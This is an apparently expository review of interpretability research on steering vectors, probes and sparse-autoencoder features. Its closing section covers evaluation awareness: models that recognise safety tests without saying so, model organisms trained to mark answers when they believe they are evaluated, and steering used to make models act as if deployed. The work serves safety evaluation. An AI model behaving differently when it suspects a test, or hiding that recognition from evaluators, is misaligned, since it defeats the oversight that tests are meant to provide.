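Weak steering is an unlikely explanation. At α = 1.5, the added vector was about 17% as long as the activation, and between 38% and 56% of the answers changed in three conditions that Liu examined closely. Steering with the vectors for each error type at this strength corrected 32% of the wrong answers and made 17% of the right ones wrong. The gains and losses cancelled out because the model had nearly twice as many right answers as wrong ones.

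The grid covers strength better than depth, since every setting in Llama stayed within layers 11 to 19. Liu's positive control steered towards refusal at layer 27 and strength 6, and raised refusals from 4 to 9 out of 50. This confirms that the code works, but it doesn't show that an edit at layer 16 and strength 1.5 can produce an intended change.

Liu also removed the overthinking direction at layer 16. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points, as 131 wrong answers became right and 177 right answers became wrong. If the direction carried only an error signal, accuracy should have stayed the same or improved. On a subset of 300 questions, removing the direction lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, while removing each of ten random directions raised it by an average of 0.3 points. The model therefore seems to depend on something along the overthinking direction.

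Liu gives two interpretations that fit equally well. The overthinking signal may share its direction with computations that the model needs for the task, or the direction itself may be necessary for correct reasoning. About 88% of the overthinking vector, measured by squared length, lies along a direction shared by all the types of error, compared with about 0.1% of the refusal vector. This would explain why refusal can be steered with few side effects. But the comparison covers only two concepts, and a gentler version of the removal led to a non-significant drop of 2.1 points.

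The timing of steering may matter as much as its direction. The probe read the last token of the finished response, after the model had made its mistake. A probe at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, reached only 54.4%, against 50% for chance. So the signal develops mostly while the model writes, but steering acts from the first word onwards. A probe that detects an error afterwards may not have found a state that the experimenter could have changed beforehand.

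### Tests that separate the explanations

The same empty grid can have several causes, and each predicts a different result if the experimenter goes on to do more than steer:

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Later layers cancel the edit | Measure the added component at each later layer, then hold it at its steered value | The component fades, and holding it in place produces the effect |
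| The vector captures only part of the concept | Replace the whole activation with one from a run that expresses the concept | The replacement works where the vector fails |
| The concept is spread over several layers | Replace activations at one layer, then at several | The edit at one layer persists, but only replacing several has the effect |
| The concept is nonlinear | Compare linear and nonlinear probes on new texts, and fixed vectors with edits that depend on the activation | The nonlinear methods do better |
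| The model doesn't use what the probe reads | Remove the direction, check that probes now fail, and compare with removing random directions | The answers don't change |

Cancellation can be distinguished from spread by measuring the component at later layers, but not by steering several layers at once, which could overcome either. If the component has vanished five layers after the injection, something cancelled it, as apparently happened to the injected happiness in *Stories in Space*. If it is still there and the answer hasn't changed, the model may be relying on copies of the concept elsewhere, for instance at earlier tokens. Liu's attempts at steering three and five layers are some evidence against cancellation within the middle of the network, but the 13 layers after the last edit could still have undone the steering.

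As in the unlearning case, replacing a whole activation is risky because the new activation may already contain the answer. The experimenter can reduce this risk by using a layer where the answer isn't yet readable, or by taking the activation from a text that shares the concept but has a different answer.

Liu combined up to five directions and applied the same combination to every question. A fixed sum of vectors is itself a single vector, so the combinations tried new directions but did not test whether a single vector is too simple.

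Liu trained a small neural network, whose correction could vary between questions, to move the activations of overthinking errors at layer 16 towards the average for correct answers. It corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct ones wrong, a gain of 2.8 points (p = 0.025). Nonlinear probes had read the error types no better than linear ones, so the signal was probably not hidden in a nonlinear form. The network may have succeeded because different questions need different corrections. But a fixed vector could be just as good, since the best fixed combination gained 1.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to +4.4.

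Of the three studies, only Liu's removed a direction to test whether the model used it. The same test would be especially useful in Xun's models. If removing the probe's direction left the answer scores unchanged but a new probe could still read the variable, the activations would hold a spare copy like the one in the two-coordinate example. Liu also applied Billa's logit-lens measure, which reached 58.6% while the probe reached 81.5%, as expected for a concept that is present but not aligned with the output words.

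### Unsteerable by which method

Building the vector differently can sometimes turn a null result into a clear effect. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) tested 512 concepts, including fears, moods, loved places, famous people and kinds of expert. To build each vector, they ran 400 prompts through the model. Half began with an instruction to adopt the concept, such as to personify someone who is afraid of marriage.

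Earlier work on this benchmark always took activations from the same one of the four tokens that mark the start of the model's reply. Davarmanesh and colleagues' first change was to choose among the four separately at each layer, using the token that attended most to the instruction.

The second change replaced the label for how strongly each prompt counts as an example of the concept. Usually, every prompt that contains the instruction is labelled 1. The new label is the amount of attention from the chosen token to the instruction, because an instruction to fear snakes matters a great deal to a question about fears and very little to one about the colour of the sky.

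These are the success rates in Llama-3.1-8B when they steered nearly every layer at once:

| Type of concept | Token used in earlier work | A different fixed token | Token chosen by attention | Attention-based labels as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 10.3% | 74.5% | 72.7% | 91.5% |
| Loved places | 20.0% | 76.7% | 77.9% | 95.6% |
| Famous people | 62.5% | 46.4% | 62.7% | 93.6% |
| Experts | 54.7% | 36.3% | 78.6% | 96.5% |
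| Moods | 99.0% | 72.5% | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| Average | 49.3% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 94.8% |

With the token used in earlier work, fears look almost impossible to steer and moods look easy, but the two are about equally steerable with another token a few positions away. A stronger push or a different injection layer would not necessarily have revealed this, because the problem was in the vector. Changing the algorithm that computes the vector helped much less than changing the token. Five algorithms averaged between 40% and 49% at the original token, while using attention to choose the token raised the ordinary difference in means from 42% to 74%.

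GPT-4o judged the answers to five questions per concept, and each question counted as a success if any of the strengths tried had worked. The best strength could differ between questions, so these percentages may overstate what any single setting would achieve. The runs with attention-based labels also tried ten strengths instead of six, but this doesn't explain their advantage, because the ordinary labels still averaged about 78% when given the same wider range. A more permissive method can also lead to the opposite error of mistaking a steering effect for evidence of a hidden concept.

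The improvement didn't carry over to every model. Attention-based labels raised the average from 74.7% to 83.0% in Llama-3.3-70B, but lowered it from 83.0% to 72.5% in Llama-3.1-70B. Tripling the original 400 prompts raised the Llama-3.1-70B average to 84.3%. With only 400 prompts, the method that worked better in the 8-billion-parameter model would have made more concepts in Llama-3.1-70B appear unsteerable than the older labels would.

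These are failures to show what a model can represent, since the benchmark tests whether a model can adopt a fear or a mood, not whether it already has one in an ordinary conversation. A covert concept is probably a harder target, because the experimenter may have no instruction that reliably activates it. Without one, the experimenter can't use the model's attention to the instruction to choose the token or weight the examples.

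## Steering effects that do not confirm a hidden concept

Steering can also succeed without showing that the model had the concept beforehand. This is easiest to see in experiments that steer with labeled directions from sparse autoencoders. These networks rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

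Researchers often check a feature's label by steering along the feature at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that this check covers only one cell of a grid and that other cells can support a different label. Their grid keeps the layer fixed and varies the strength and the kind of vector, which can be a single feature, the sum of several features or a random direction.

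### One direction, two labels

Qwen3-1.7B usually answers questions such as "Are you sentient?" with a disclaimer about being a language model. One feature at layer 20 had the label "AI self-disclaimer". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered along it at five strengths and collected 12 answers to each of eight questions about the model's identity. They counted an answer as intact if it repeated no five-word sequence and more than 60% of its words were distinct.

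| Strength | Answers with a disclaimer | Flagged by the standard detector | Variety of words (unsteered = 1) | Intact answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% | 10.4% | 0.58 | 29.2% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0% | 0.94 | 89.6% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 0% | 1 | 92.7% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| +1000 | 0% | 2.1% | 0.16 | 0% |

These strengths multiply a vector of length 1. Judging by how much they lengthened and turned the activation, strengths of 500 and 1000 correspond to relative strengths of about 0.6 and 1.2.

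Steering at −1000 almost eliminates the disclaimers, so an experimenter who tried only that strength would accept the label "disclaimer feature". At +500, such a feature should produce at least as many disclaimers as before, but the rate falls by more than half. The model writes sentences such as "I am deep in contemplation and introspection", and contemplative words rise from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words, which suggests the label "contemplation". At +1000 the disclaimers are gone, but the contemplative phrases repeat in loops, so the absence of disclaimers reflects broken text as much as a change of subject.

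The original label may have been poor. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave two separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 the texts that most activated the feature, both described introspective reflection and neither mentioned disclaimers. Two runs that were shown the text steered at +500 described a contemplative framing "applied indiscriminately to any topic". Steering showed that the framing spreads to recipes and car engines, but a more careful reading of the original texts would already have removed much of the conflict.

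Without steering, 81.7% of the model's answers to open-ended questions such as "what fascinates you?" already contained words like "consciousness", "meaning" and "existence". Steering made this style more extreme and carried it into other topics. Because the vocabulary was already present, this change does not show that the disclaimers had been hiding a contemplative voice.

Gemma-2-2B is a cleaner case. Steering a feature with a similar label at a strength of −200 reduced the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share that spoke mainly as "we" from 5.6% to 100%. The text was almost as varied as before, and 88.9% of the answers were intact. But every answer used "we", including the 61.1% that still had a disclaimer, so the new voice often accompanied the disclaimer instead of replacing it.

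An effect that rises and then falls with strength is not enough to show a second meaning. In a test of another Qwen feature, labelled "metaphysical questions", philosophical words appeared in 48.6% of answers without steering, 51.4% at +500 and 1.4% at +1000. At +1000, 88.9% of the answers were word loops or jumbled text, so the drop came from the text breaking down. A change in the effect can be evidence of a second meaning only if the text remains coherent at that strength.

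Labelling features from a few steering strengths is still common. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, characterised features in Gemma-3-4B by steering at two strengths, plus and minus twice each feature's peak activation. They varied the prompts much more thoroughly, using 12 in three settings, and kept a feature only if its effect was consistent in at least two groups of outputs. This protects against a label that fits only one prompt, but it can't reveal a feature whose effect at half its peak activation differs from its effect at twice the peak.

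### Removing one feature out of three

Removal tests have a similar problem if a model carries related information along several directions. If any one of three directions is enough to produce an answer, removing just one doesn't change the answer, and only removing all three reveals the dependence.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report a similar pattern in Qwen. They tested the disclaimer feature and two others, labelled "philosophy of mind" and "wonder". The three directions were nearly perpendicular. Suppressing any one at −500 left recipes, car engine explanations and tyre-changing instructions intact. Suppressing all three at −500 sometimes kept an answer's layout but replaced its content with invented codes. A tomato soup recipe listed its difficulty as "Beginner (Vc. 100+)". The engine explanation got stuck repeating "high-pressure". Suppressing two at a time left most recipes and tyre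 instructions readable, but every pair broke the engine explanation.

Part of this difference comes from the dose. The sum of the three unit vectors has a length of 1.91, so suppressing all three at −500 is about as strong as suppressing one at −955. In Qwen, suppressing the philosophy feature alone at −1000 produced the invented codes in 1 of 90 answers, compared with 7 of 72 for the three together, and the confidence intervals overlap slightly. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering one feature about as hard as all three damaged 12.5% of the unrelated answers, compared with 20.8% for the three together. With 24 answers in each condition, this difference is not clear.

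Five other sets of three features, chosen because they were active on the unrelated tasks and matched for length, produced none of these codes in 360 answers. So the choice of features matters, at least for this kind of damage.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the three features are jointly necessary for writing answers with real content. But they subtracted a fixed amount instead of removing only the activation that was present. The philosophy feature's average activation was only about 12 higher on introspective texts than on recipes and repair instructions. Unless the dictionary's directions are unusually long, subtracting 500 did far more than remove the feature and left an unnatural negative value. The soup recipe may have failed because of that value, even if recipes never depended on the feature.

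The result is still a good reason not to rely on removing one direction. A better test is to set all three components to their average values on neutral texts, then train a new probe to see whether the information is still readable. If it is, the experimenter removes the direction the new probe found and repeats the process. Once no probe can find the concept, an unchanged answer is much better evidence that the model doesn't use it.

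### Random directions as a control for size

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered along each of 50 random directions at −1000 to check that an effect doesn't come from the size of the change to the activation alone. This made the activation 1.58 times as long and gave it a cosine of 0.64 with the original. Suppressing the three features together made it 1.50 times as long, with the same cosine.

They then searched both sets of answers for invented codes. The three features produced them in 7 of 72 answers (9.7%, 95% confidence interval 4.8% to 18.7%), and the random directions in 6 of 2,400 (0.25%, 0.11% to 0.54%). On the soup recipe alone, the features produced them in 4 of 12 answers and the random directions in 2 of 400. Three of the six hits among the random directions were ordinary brackets such as "fiscal year (FY)", so the true rate for random directions is lower.

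The 2,400 answers come from only 50 random directions, and the three-feature sum is a single direction, so it also helps to compare the sum with each random direction separately. Each random direction produced 48 answers, with at most two hits (4.2%). The three-feature sum had a higher hit rate than all 50. If it were no different from a random direction, it would have the highest rate about 2% of the time.

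The result depends on which kind of damage the experimenter counts. The search looked for bracketed capital letters and for "Vc." followed by a number, patterns that seem to have been chosen from the damaged answers. By the standard test for broken text, the random directions did worse, with 8.5% of answers flagged against 4.2%. They also reduced word variety to 0.65 of its usual level, so they are not a harmless baseline. The comparison would have been more convincing if the experimenter had chosen the damage pattern from half of the answers and counted it in the other half.

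Random directions and features also differ in how strongly later layers respond to them. Most random directions probably have little to do with anything the model computes, so a feature could have a larger effect just because the model uses it for something. Unrelated features, like the five sets of three, are a stricter control for whether the effect is specific to the labelled concept. Matched random directions test only whether the size of the push alone explains the result.

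### Broken text that passes the detector

Many steering studies filter their outputs with simple rules about repetition and length. The version that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested flags an answer if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats one word at least six times in a row, or repeats one character at least 21 times in a row. An answer that keeps repeating a phrase such as "I ponder on the nature of" passes all three rules.

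To catch such text, they divided the number of distinct words in each answer by the total, and compared the average with that of unsteered answers to the same prompts. When they amplified the three Qwen features together at +500, the detector flagged none of the answers about soup, engines and tyres, but the ratio averaged 0.35 of its unsteered level and no answer was intact. Philosophical words appeared in 88.9% of these answers, so a sweep that counted concept words and filtered out loops would have recorded this setting as a great success.

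Steering can carry a concept into unrelated text without this damage. Steering with a Llama feature at a strength of +10 put the feature's vocabulary into 50 to 80% of the answers on each of the same three tasks. The words stayed as varied as usual, and 83.3% of the answers were intact. The detector gave a clean result in both cases, so it could not tell them apart.

Another common check measures how surprising the steered text is to the unsteered model. This check can accept repetitive text and reject a real change of style, because repeated phrases are easier to predict. One Qwen feature produced strings of comma-separated words that were only 1.3 times as surprising as normal output, while the contemplative text at +500 was 6.8 times as surprising. A filter that accepts anything below twice the normal level would keep the strings of words and discard the contemplative text.

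Counting distinct words can also mislead, because jumbled or very short text can score well on variety. One of the unrelated feature sets produced answers with more varied words than usual (1.17), although the standard detector flagged 54.2% of them. An experimenter needs both measures, and preferably human ratings, which Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did not collect.

They also looked for other features whose meaning changes with strength, screening 50 of them in Qwen with 12,000 answers. Their rule flagged only the feature that produced the strings of words. They then applied a stricter filter and took the ten remaining settings where the vocabulary had changed most. Reviewers rejected all ten as broken text. By rank, the ten should have included the disclaimer feature at +500, which is another reason to rely more on Gemma's result than Qwen's. The screen can't show how common such changes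 are, because Qwen's text breaks down at about the same strengths that change its style.

### Steering vectors without the expected feature

Another way to check what a steering vector represents is to break it into features and look for the concept among them. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, did this for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B, using four steering methods at five layers. Many of the concepts came from *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering and concept detection. The expected feature was among the top 20 for at most 0.4% of the concepts, and none of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance.

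If the dictionary had 16,000 features and each concept had one correct feature, 20 random guesses would find it about 0.12% of the time. For 950 concepts, chance would give about one success, while a 0.4% success rate would give about four. The vectors that resembled any features mostly matched those for formatting and syntax. Vectors trained by gradient descent changed behaviour the most and were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts.

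Shukla interprets this as a disconnect between what steering does and what the vectors represent. But the search is itself a test that came up empty, and its sensitivity matters. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, show how a sparse autoencoder can miss what a vector contains. They built a corrigibility vector for Gemma-2-2B and put it through the autoencoder's encoder, which computes

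f(a) = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

Here b_enc is a constant and σ sets negative values to zero. The constant is tuned to full activations, which are much longer than steering vectors, so for a short vector it outweighs everything else. The corrigibility vector and a vector of zeros shared four of their five strongest features, and the strongest had almost the same value in both, 95 and 89.

Lengthening the vector doesn't solve the problem. The constant is there partly to offset the background that all activations share. A difference in means lacks that background, so it is an abnormal input for the encoder at any length.

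Of the features that were active on either set of example texts, 51.2% were more active on the texts without the behaviour, so the vector should subtract them. The encoder also loses this information, because it can't output negative values. Subtracting one feature can instead appear as adding another that points the opposite way.

If Shukla's decompositions passed the vectors through the encoder unchanged, that alone could explain much of the failure. It can't explain why the gradient-trained vectors were nearly perpendicular to the expected features, because comparing two directions doesn't involve the encoder. But a small overlap may be enough to steer. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiments, the part of a concept vector that led to reports made up only about a quarter of its length.

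The dictionary could also lack the right feature. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that many different dictionaries can reconstruct activations about equally well, so a given concept may not have its own feature. The concept may be spread over several features, or the matching feature may have the wrong label.

Two controls would show how much the low recovery rate means. The experimenter could first check that the expected feature becomes active on new texts about the concept, and exclude concepts that fail this check. They could then build vectors from known features, with the length and background of real steering vectors, and measure how often the method recovers those features. Mayne and colleagues suggest decomposing the two sets of example activations separately and subtracting afterwards, which keeps the encoder's inputs normal and preserves the negative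 part. Until someone runs such checks, the low rate shows only that this method couldn't confirm the labels, and what the vectors contain remains unknown.

### Other routes to the same behaviour

A vector may also work through something that only accompanies the intended concept. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) suspected in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that vectors for "correctness" often represent which answer the model is already likely to give. They defined an answer's mass as the total probability of all outputs that lead to it. For most questions, a good model assigns the most mass to the correct answer, so examples of correct and wrong answers also differ in likelihood.

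To separate the two, they steered Gemma-3-4B with one fixed vector, built to favour correct answers, on a social bias test and a safety test. The vector favoured whichever answer the model already preferred, whether correct or wrong. They also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, labelled by which one the model gave the higher probability. In two of the tests, these probes still picked out correct answers better than a baseline built on average log-probability.

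An experimenter who tests such a vector on questions the model mostly gets right will see accuracy rise and may conclude that the model has a hidden sense of truth. Reporting separately on questions the model gets wrong without steering would expose the problem. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) runs a related check by applying edits meant to repair a reasoning error to rules the model already handles well, where a real repair should do no harm. The edits often pushed the model towards one answer label regardless of the rule.

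Steering can even change the output through a pathway that the concept never normally affects. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this effect in edits that copy one component of an activation from one run to another. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 2 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, but later layers ignore it. The second affects the output but is 0 in every unedited run. Copying the component along the diagonal (1, 1) from a run with the concept into one without it changes (0, 0) to (1, 1). This changes the output because the second coordinate is now 1, even though the concept itself never changes that coordinate. Steering along the diagonal would have the same effect.

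Replacing the whole activation exposes the problem, because it changes (0, 0) to (2, 0) without changing the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* argues that edits to the residual stream are less prone to this illusion than edits inside a feed-forward block. But *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that the residual-stream direction validated in that paper had a larger effect than replacing the whole activation, which suggests that the edit did more than reproduce the natural difference. It also mentions other researchers' reply that such effects can still be meaningful. They may be meaningful for studying what the network can compute, but they don't help establish that a concept was active before the edit.

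### From control to representation

Joshi and colleagues describe the general problem in terms of causal inference, which distinguishes three kinds of claim. An associational claim is that two things occur together, as when a probe predicts refusal from an activation. An interventional claim is that changing one thing changes another on average. A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different. Evidence for one kind of claim doesn't establish the next.

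If the output distribution under steering, p(y | do(h := h + αv)), changes with α, the experimenter has found what Joshi and colleagues call a control handle, a way to influence behaviour. Saying that the model represents honesty, or has a refusal variable, is a further claim that v corresponds to something the model itself uses to produce the answer. The vector may instead mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut. It also isn't unique. If adding some vector u never affects the output at the strengths tested, v and v + u steer equally well, and steering at those strengths cannot show which is the concept's direction.

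Changing a model's behaviour by steering a component also does not show that the model needs that component, since other pathways could produce the same behaviour. Joshi and colleagues say that showing this need requires counterfactual evidence. Part of gathering that evidence is easier with language models than in most sciences, because an experimenter can rerun the same prompt with the same random seed and change only the activation. It is harder to know that the edit changed only the intended concept.

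Joshi and colleagues argue that a steering vector found on one set of prompts may fail on another, and that knowing why it works helps predict when it will fail. They are responding to the objection that interpretability research should aim at useful results, so a vector that works reliably may be enough.

These are the main kinds of additional evidence and the alternative explanation that each would count against:

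| Additional evidence | Alternative explanation |
|---|---|
| A probe reads the concept from unsteered activations on new texts | Steering supplied the concept |
| The effect appears while the text stays varied and free of loops | The text is breaking down |
| Matched random directions and unrelated features don't have the effect | Any push of that size would do |
| The same vector works with other formats and topics | The vector captures the form of the examples |
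| Answers that were already right, and related properties, stay the same | The edit creates a general bias |
| Replacing the whole activation has a similar effect | The edit opens a pathway the concept doesn't normally use |
| Removing every direction that carries the concept changes the behaviour | The model doesn't use the concept |

The test with other formats can be hard to pass. *Causality ≠ Invariance* studied vectors that make a model perform a task it has seen in examples. Vectors taken from open-ended questions were nearly perpendicular to vectors taken from multiple-choice questions about the same concept, even though they worked well in their own format. Vectors built from attention heads that respond to the concept similarly in every format were more stable across formats. A vector that fails in a new format may therefore still be part of how the model does the task, but it can't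 be the model's general representation of the concept.

Showing that a steering effect is narrow is also harder than showing that the steered text is fluent. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé distinguish preserving fluency and unrelated abilities from preserving behaviour closely related to the target. A vector for refusing harmful requests could leave general knowledge untouched and still make the model refuse harmless questions about the same subjects.

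Only some of this evidence exists for the contemplative voice in Qwen. The voice reappeared at +500 on eight introspective prompts that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had not used to find the features, but all eight invited the same kind of answer. Only 12 of 96 answers about the model's identity were intact at that strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen didn't replace whole activations or remove the feature's actual contribution, so the experiment can't show whether the unsteered model depended on the feature's direction when it wrote its disclaimers.

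## Evaluation awareness: removed, or no longer spoken

A safety test is only informative if a model behaves in it as it would in ordinary use. Many current models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, an ability called evaluation awareness, and may refuse a harmful request because it looks like a test. Evaluators therefore steer models away from the concept of a test and observe how they behave. When Anthropic suppressed representations of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, particularly cooperation with harmful system prompts.

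The usual sign of evaluation awareness is a remark in the model's written reasoning, such as "This appears to be a test." If the remarks stop after steering, the model may no longer recognise the test, or it may recognise it and not say so. In the second case, the evaluator would mistake how the model behaves when it recognises a test for how it behaves in deployment.

### Counting remarks

Even without steering, a model can recognize evaluations more often while mentioning them less. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute on two successive Claude models. When asked after the interaction, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it brought up the subject unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. Asking afterwards may itself suggest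 to the model that it was being evaluated, even if it hadn't thought so while answering.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what six open models encode with what appears in their responses. They built a direction from 16 pairs of short prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". At the best layer, this direction separated benchmark questions from real users' messages with an AUC above 0.7 in every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty benchmark showed no sign of awareness. Across individual prompts, the activation's position along the direction had a correlation below 0.19 with a judge's score for awareness, and in four of the six models a random direction did better.

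This could mean that the models often recognise a test without saying so. It could also mean that the direction picks up something else, since benchmark questions differ from real messages in topic, style and length.

Heidari and colleagues also swept layers and strengths in four of the models, up to the full length of an average activation in steps of a fifth. Steering towards evaluation raised the judge's score, on a scale from 0 to 3, by as much as 1.5 in Qwen3-8B but only 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. In Qwen3-32B, many combinations of layer and strength produced empty responses, which they excluded. These increases show that the direction can make a model talk about tests, but the injection supplied the concept. Evaluators need the opposite push, towards deployment, but the sweep could show almost nothing about its effect because the models hardly ever mentioned tests and their scores were already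 near zero.

### Models with a known deployment behaviour

Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, avoided this problem by using a model organism, a model trained to have the property under study. Their model adds type hints (optional labels for the kind of data a variable holds) to Python code during evaluation but not in deployment. The experimenters therefore knew that it should leave out type hints if steering made it act as though it were deployed.

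They built the vector from the same 16 prompt pairs and applied it at a strength of 0.6 to the tokens of the user's message and the model's reply. The model then wrote fewer type hints, even when the prompt still contained a cue that it was in an evaluation. Type hints have nothing to do with safety, so there is no obvious reason why a vector that happened to make the model less cautious would remove them. But the model had been trained to treat any contact with one fictional evaluation company as a sign of evaluation. Steering that overrides this learned association might not override a suspicion that a model forms from many small cues.

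Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism that works on more kinds of task. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 90 million tokens of documents describing a fictional family of models that put the sign § in their answers whenever they believe they are in an evaluation. Further training removed most talk of evaluation from the reasoning. The model then put the sign in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU questions, but it remarked on the test-like question in only 17% of a sample of reasoning texts. When the model was told that it was not in an evaluation, the sign appeared in 0.1% of answers, so the multiple-choice format alone did not trigger it.

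An evaluator can use this organism to test how steering settings affect recognition that the model doesn't voice. Donnelly and colleagues tried steering eleven groups of six layers spaced four apart, at 4%, 8% and 12% of the typical activation length per layer. They discarded settings that lowered accuracy by more than 5 points on StrategyQA, a set of general reasoning questions, then refined the strength for the best vector, which came from Hua and colleagues' 16 pairs.

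The best layers for steering towards deployment were 20 to 40 of 64. At 12% strength, steering there cut the share of StrategyQA answers with the sign from 98.1% to 46.6% with almost no loss of accuracy. At 14%, the share fell to 29.6%, but accuracy dropped by 7.4 points. Moving the layer range four layers earlier or later at 12% gave shares of 53.6% and 57.4%. The best layers for steering towards evaluation were 8 to 28. An evaluator who chose layers by making the model more suspicious and then negated the vector would therefore have used a worse setting.

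The chosen setting did not work equally well everywhere:

| Test material | Answers with §, unsteered | Steered towards deployment | Told it is not an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 99.7% | 90.6% | 0.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 99.9% | 79.1% | 0.5% |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 63.2% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| EvalAwareBench (requests with added test cues) | 11.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| WildChat (real users' messages) | 14.8% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

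Steering nearly eliminated the sign where it was already uncommon, but nine in ten MMLU answers still had it. An evaluator who tuned the steering on StrategyQA and assumed it would work as well on other benchmarks would be badly wrong about MMLU. Reading the model's reasoning would not reliably reveal the mistake, because this model seldom mentions tests there.

Another limitation is that the sign tracks cues that make a question look like an exam question, but not suspicions about why someone is making a request. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, such suspicions appeared in 14% of the original model's reasoning texts, while the organism used the sign in only 5% of its answers. The sign is also an output, so steering could in principle stop the organism from writing it without removing the recognition.

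Reading the activations directly doesn't yet settle whether the recognition is gone or only unspoken. Donnelly and colleagues tried to predict the sign from earlier activations. Just before the reasoning began, the direction from the 16 pairs had a median AUC of 0.485 across four benchmarks, no better than chance, although steering along it changed how often the sign appeared. This reverses the cases where a probe could read a concept but steering along its direction had no effect. The best of ten probes reached 0.661 and the best of 22 Jacobian-lens measures reached 0.717, but each was near chance on at least one benchmark. A drop in a probe's score after steering is therefore weak evidence that the recognition is gone.

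### Refusals that fall for another reason

Real safety evaluations usually measure refusal rather than a harmless behaviour. The steering vector may point partly against refusal itself, which would make the model refuse less often even if its view of the situation stayed the same. The evaluator may then wrongly conclude that the model's caution depended on recognising the test.

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, examined this in the reasoning model QwQ-32B. They steered it away from evaluation with the vector from the 16 pairs, at strength 0.6. They steered six of the model's 64 layers; steering all of them had produced incoherent text. They chose layers 7, 8, 19, 44 and 45 because the vector best separated test prompts from deployment prompts there, and added layer 41, the best layer for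 a vector from a different prompt pair.

Feng and colleagues compared this with a more targeted edit to single neurons in the feed-forward blocks. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to its activity. They ranked nearly 1.8 million neurons by how much their activity differed between sentences that mention a test and the rest of the reasoning, then held the top 5,000 at their average activity in the other sentences. Before the edit, between 12.6% and 51.8% of responses mentioned a test, across QwQ-32B and three versions of OLMo 3. After it, at most 1.4% did. Editing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

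These are the results for QwQ-32B on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks that involve tools, and SorryBench, a set of unsafe requests:

| Benchmark | Intervention | Responses that mention a test | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | None | 14.0% | 31.0% |
| AgentHarm | Steering | 11.0% | 23.1% |
| AgentHarm | 10,000 neurons held | 1.5% | 22.3% |
| SorryBench | None | 9.2% | 59.4% |
| SorryBench | Steering | 3.5% | 51.7% |
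| SorryBench | 20,000 neurons held | 0.0% | 50.4% |

On AgentHarm, steering reduced refusals by about 8 percentage points but mentions by only 3, so the missing mentions can't explain most of the drop in refusals, even if every one would have led to a refusal. The comparison between the two methods is less fair, because Feng and colleagues ran the full experiment only at a steering strength of 0.6, although the text in an eight-prompt pilot was still coherent at twice that strength. They also chose the layers by how well they could be read, which can be a poor guide to where steering works. A wider sweep might have found a layer and strength that suppressed mentions better.

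To find out why refusals fell, Feng and colleagues repeated the neuron edit while protecting the refusal direction. If the edit changes a block's output by Δ, and r̂ is that layer's refusal direction scaled to length 1, the protected edit is

Δ′ = Δ − (Δ·r̂)r̂

This leaves the block's output along r̂ unchanged and keeps the rest of the edit. With 20,000 neurons on SorryBench, the plain edit lowered refusals by 9.3 points, and protecting the refusal direction restored 48% of that loss. Another 47% of the loss came from responses that did not mention a test even without the edit. Only 5% came from responses that did, and the confidence interval for that share includes zero. The written remarks about a test therefore seem to matter little. The 47% is an upper limit on how much unspoken recognition contributed, because it includes the effect of any other internal change the edit caused.

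Whether the 48% is a measurement error depends on how the model works. If the neurons carry two unrelated functions, the drop in refusals is not evidence about evaluation awareness. But recognising a test may make the model refuse through these neurons' effect on the refusal direction, and protecting that direction would then block a real effect of awareness. The experiment shows that evaluation awareness and refusal are linked in these neurons, but it doesn't distinguish between these explanations. An evaluator can apply the same subtraction to a steering vector and report refusals with and without the subtraction. A large gap between the two figures would show that the conclusion depends heavily on which explanation is right.

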